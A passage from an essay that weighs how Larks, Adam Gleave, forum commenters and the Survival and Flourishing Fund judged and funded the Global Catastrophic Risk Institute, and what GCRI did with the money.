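The 2018 decision is the most informative, because Larks explained it at length. Larks decided against MIRI because it kept most of its research private, and it already had a large budget and reserves. FHI had to set aside the money for a researcher's whole contract in advance, which Larks thought made research there more expensive to fund. The quality and quantity of CHAI's work had impressed Larks, and CHAI seemed to have more room for funding than FHI, meaning that extra money would let it do more useful work.

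Larks then compared GCRI with CSER, because both covered several risks and mainly wrote strategy papers. Larks wasn't sure that GCRI had produced less than CSER in total, and GCRI had spent far less, so it looked "significantly better". This judgement concerned value for money within one kind of research, and did not mean that Larks preferred GCRI's papers to CHAI's technical work.

The choice between GCRI and AI Impacts depended on how each planned to grow. AI Impacts' plan carried the risk of hiring strangers, and it already had enough money to try expanding. It held just over $400,000 and planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019, so it had funding for slightly more than a year. GCRI had enough for about half a year at its target budget. Larks said a donation to AI Impacts might follow in 2019 if it grew successfully. Readers can check this reasoning, but GCRI had also told Larks things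 in confidence that may have affected the decision.

In 2021 Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers pass donors' money on to researchers and projects, many of them too small or obscure for ordinary donors to find. Larks valued its support for individual safety researchers and wanted it to have enough money that skilled people could make a career of its grants. Larks estimated that the fund had given out nearly $5 million that year, 85% of it for things Larks would have funded too. When Larks asked the organisations under review which other group they most wanted funded, the fund was the clear winner. Its public reporting had been poor, but Larks was satisfied with what the managers had shared privately. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was probably Larks' second choice.

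Larks didn't mention GCRI when explaining the decision. Larks said that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies, already had the money for their plans, or disclosed too little for anyone to evaluate them. GCRI was a charity that reported its finances, so only the second reason could apply, and only barely, because GCRI had just 1.7 years of reserves. Larks may have thought GCRI had enough money, or may no longer have counted its research among the best. Larks didn't say, but the cooler tone of the review fits the latter explanation.

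Larks had also become more willing to let others choose which organisations to fund. In 2018 Larks declined to give through the Future of Life Institute, which was also making research grants, preferring to evaluate organisations directly. By 2021 Larks was giving to a fund that made those choices for its donors. Larks therefore didn't give directly to any research organisation in that year's review, so the decision is weak evidence about GCRI in particular.

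Larks did not recommend GCRI to readers in the first three reviews, so there was no recommendation to withdraw later. The 2016 decision comes closest to advice. It begins by telling readers to donate to MIRI and FHI, but the sentence about GCRI states only what Larks would do. In 2017 and 2018 Larks presented the donations as a personal decision and encouraged readers to make their own. In 2021, because of the conflicts of interest, Larks said explicitly that the choice should not be considered a "recommendation".

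## How other donors and readers judged GCRI, and what it did next

Like Larks, Adam Gleave studied GCRI before giving it money. He did so in 2018, after winning a donor lottery.

### Gleave's grant and his advice

In a donor lottery, people pay into a common pot, and one of them, picked at random, recommends where all of it should go. *Donor lottery 2018 is live* (2018) explains that each person's chance of winning is proportional to what they paid in. Someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 1% chance of directing the whole sum, so on average they direct $1,000. But only the winner has to spend weeks studying charities, and the effort is worthwhile with that much to give away.

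Gleave won the first block of the 2017 donor lottery and gave part of the money to GCRI. He explained his choices in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018), mainly to help other donors, because several of the organisations he supported still had large funding gaps. He also set out how he planned to evaluate his grants, so that readers could hold him to it.

He advised GCRI to put quality before quantity, and GCRI replied that it had made institutional changes. The advice calls into question Larks' praise in his early reviews, which was largely for how much GCRI produced on so little money. A donor who rewards this gives a think tank a reason to write many papers quickly.

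It is hard to tell whether GCRI followed the advice. Larks had fewer of its papers to discuss in 2021 than in 2018, which could mean that its researchers were taking more care over each one or that they had become less productive.

### Support from people who knew GCRI

Two readers supported GCRI in comments on the 2017 review. One had donated to GCRI the year before, then switched to MIRI after enjoying working there. This reader thought GCRI had since improved and wanted both groups to get more money.

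The other, who had worked for both FHI and CSER, mostly repeated a comment from the year before and said it now applied more strongly. The commenter wrote that Baum and his colleague David Denkenberger had been generous with their expertise and had introduced people at FHI and CSER to useful contacts in biosecurity, risk analysis and governance. The commenter added that GCRI was bringing talented people into the field, and that one of its research associates had given one of the best-received talks at the commenter's own conference.

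This is useful testimony about work that Larks could not assess, because the commenter had seen it at first hand and had some reason not to praise a group that competed with CSER for donations. But GCRI and CSER were on friendly terms. CSER hosted a talk by Baum on GCRI's main research project, *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, and by 2021 he was an honorary research affiliate at CSER.

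The same commenter argued that GCRI had never had a chance to show what it could do. It was badly placed to win large grants elsewhere and could plan only a short way ahead. Giving it more money would therefore be partly an experiment. If GCRI did well, donors could give more, and if it did badly, they would have lost a modest sum and learned something. This argument depends on donors looking at the results afterwards, but they don't need to be sure beforehand that GCRI would use the money well.

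In a later forum discussion of Gleave's report, another donor said they had given the most to GCRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). ALLFED works on Denkenberger's subject, food after a catastrophe.

### Doubts about the kind of work GCRI does

Alex Flint, who wrote a long response to Larks' 2020 review, agreed with Larks that strategy research rarely changes a reader's understanding. He most wanted to fund technical work with "depth", meaning that it really advances our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. When a commenter objected that strategy research gives a view of the whole field, Flint replied that such research was important but extremely difficult to do well. He cited early work by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, as very useful examples.

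Flint was talking about strategy research in general and did not single out GCRI. He also doubted that anyone could quickly tell which papers had depth, and thought it was hard even several years later. His argument is a reason for a donor to start out sceptical of a think tank that mostly writes strategy papers, but it is little help in judging whether GCRI's papers are exceptions.

Flint also rejected Larks' model of how the field succeeds, because he thought growth driven by prestige would bury important work in noise. But he was happy to help anyone who sincerely wanted to work on AI safety, whatever their experience. GCRI's advising programme does something close to this, so by Flint's reasoning it would deserve more credit than Larks gave it.

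A reader challenged GCRI's work on ethics more directly in December 2021, when Baum took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader had looked at GCRI's research and doubted the value of AI ethics. They expected people to build powerful AI first and decide what to do with it afterwards, when they would be better at making such decisions. Baum answered in *AMA* that by then it might be too late. He accepted that waiting could work in some scenarios, but said that even in those the outcome could depend on how things were set up at the start. He added that ethics also matters for weaker AI, for example in military use.

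Baum's answer is a good reason for somebody to work on AI ethics early. It doesn't show that GCRI's papers would influence the people who build AI systems, and a donor would need to believe that as well.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

GCRI's largest outside support came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications from charities and helps wealthy donors choose between them. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, who has also made many of the grants himself. According to the forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* page, GCRI had received nearly $450,000 from five rounds of these grants by June 2022.

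SFF calls its method the S-Process. A small group of recommenders studies the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars to a charity would do and how quickly the benefit falls as the grant grows. The funders make similar estimates about the recommenders to decide how far to trust each one with more money. A spreadsheet then simulates different ways of delegating the funders' money, and the funders can adjust the result.

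Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to allocate and thinks GCRI's first $30,000 would do more good than anything else on the list, but that further money would do more good elsewhere. GCRI then gets $30,000 from that recommender's share, even if the other recommenders would have given it nothing. SFF says that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Each recommender could also veto the group's endorsement of a grant. A published grant to GCRI probably means that at least one recommender was keen and none objected strongly enough to block it.

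The first two exact sums for GCRI in the rows below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) and *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The combined figure for early 2020 and early 2021 is the $450,000 total minus the other three rounds.

| Round | Grant to GCRI | Other grants in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $30,000 | CSER $70,000, AI Impacts $100,000 |
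| Early 2020 and early 2021 | a little under $200,000 in total | – |
| Late 2020 | $209,000 | CHAI $779,000, MIRI $543,000 |
| Early 2022 | $15,000 | – |
| 2024 | $53,000 | MIRI $54,000, ALLFED $113,000 |

In 2019 GCRI received less than CSER and AI Impacts, the two groups it had beaten in Larks' comparison a year earlier. But GCRI's $30,000 was about 21% of its 2018 spending, while the $70,000 that went to CSER, a far larger group, was about 7% of CSER's.

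The $209,000 came from Tallinn and was his fifth-largest grant in that round. It equalled about 70% of GCRI's spending in 2020. So at least one well-informed group of donors gave GCRI the most around the time Larks was writing less and less about its papers.

The grants then shrank. GCRI is not among SFF's listed recipients for late 2022, 2023 or 2025, or for the main round of 2026, which was expected to give out $63.64 million. SFF lists grants but not applications, so GCRI may not have applied each time. It also needed money less at first, because it had reserves at the end of 2021.

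Between late 2021 and 2023, Tallinn gave ALLFED nearly $2.6 million through the same process, so a loss of interest in catastrophes other than AI would not explain the change. The fund also still supported small groups that write about AI strategy. It gave AI Impacts $546,000 in late 2022 and another $341,000 a year later. Despite its early trouble growing, AI Impacts ended up raising much more from this source than GCRI did.

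It is easy to read too much into one small grant. MIRI received $54,000 in 2024, almost exactly as much as GCRI, and was then recommended for about $1.6 million in the 2025 round.

### How independent these judgements were

These donors and readers belonged to a small community, and some of them had worked together. Larks thanked Flint for helping with a draft of the 2017 review. Flint was one of the six recommenders in the 2019 round that gave GCRI $30,000, and a year later wrote the response to Larks' 2020 review. Two other recommenders, Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, took part in both the 2019 round and the late 2020 round. Tallinn also funded both rounds, so SFF's repeated support for GCRI is closer to one opinion held for several years than to several separate opinions.

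The commenters under the 2017 review had read Larks' verdict before giving their own, and one said they strongly agreed. Gleave published after Larks had praised GCRI twice. They were all judging much of the same published work and could easily have influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. Nothing here shows that any of them copied Larks, and Gleave at least had a criticism of his own. The comments on GCRI's contacts and advice are probably the most independent, because they drew on personal dealings that Larks didn't have.

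### What more money bought

In December 2018, Baum argued for expanding GCRI in *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates* (2018). With the equivalent of about one and a half full-time workers, GCRI had published six papers that year and led an initiative to inform the US Congress about AI and national security. Baum called this unusually cost-effective. GCRI had spent about $23,000 per paper based on his count of six, or about $16,000 based on the nine that Larks discussed. Both figures include the cost of the work with Congress.

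GCRI's figures implied that some of the new money would not buy extra work. It had spent about $93,000 per full-time worker in 2018:

$140,000 ÷ 1.5 = $93,000

GCRI had just raised $250,000 to cover Baum and Robert de Neufville for 2019, or $125,000 each, about a third more. At that rate, employing all three leaders full time would have cost $375,000 a year. GCRI would have had twice as much working time for about 2.7 times the money, and the extra hours might not have been as productive as Baum's. The comparison is rough because these sums include costs other than pay, but it fits Larks' worry that small organisations look cheap partly because their founders accept less than their work would normally cost.

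The $250,000 was also specifically for AI research and outreach, which may help explain why GCRI's later papers were more often about AI.

GCRI grew. McKenna Fitzgerald and Andrea Owe worked there alongside Baum and de Neufville, and every year from 2019 to 2022 GCRI invited newcomers to seek advice or collaborate. In late 2021 Baum also published a guide collecting the advice he most often gave to students and people early in their careers. GCRI's output on AI rose too, though by less than its spending. The experiment that the FHI and CSER commenter had proposed therefore had a modestly positive result. With more money, GCRI did more and took on new kinds of work, but it did not become dramatically more productive.

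GCRI's research also changed direction. Baum said in 2021 that governments were making AI policies that might last a long time, so researchers should try to influence those policies while they could. He thought that people worried about long-term risks had neglected corporate governance and ethics, and GCRI was working on both. He also saw outreach as part of the research, because talking to decision-makers showed GCRI which questions they needed answered.

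Three years after the appeal for $1.5 million, Baum still named a lack of capacity as one of GCRI's three main problems. Most directors of small charities would say the same, so this is weak evidence that the expansion failed. A clearer weakness was GCRI's dependence on one source of money. GCRI received nearly $435,000 from the SFF rounds before 2022, equal to about 60% of its spending in 2020 and 2021. In early 2022 it received $15,000, only about 4% of its planned budget for that year.

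GCRI's finances after this are harder for an outsider to follow, because SFF's grants to GCRI go to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that also receives money for other projects. Such a charity normally reports all its projects together on one tax return.

GCRI has outlasted the reviews. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) still listed his main job as executive director of GCRI, fourteen years after he helped found it. In his *Bio*, Baum describes his aim as finding practical, small-scale solutions to problems that affect the whole planet, and his subjects still include both AI and nuclear war.
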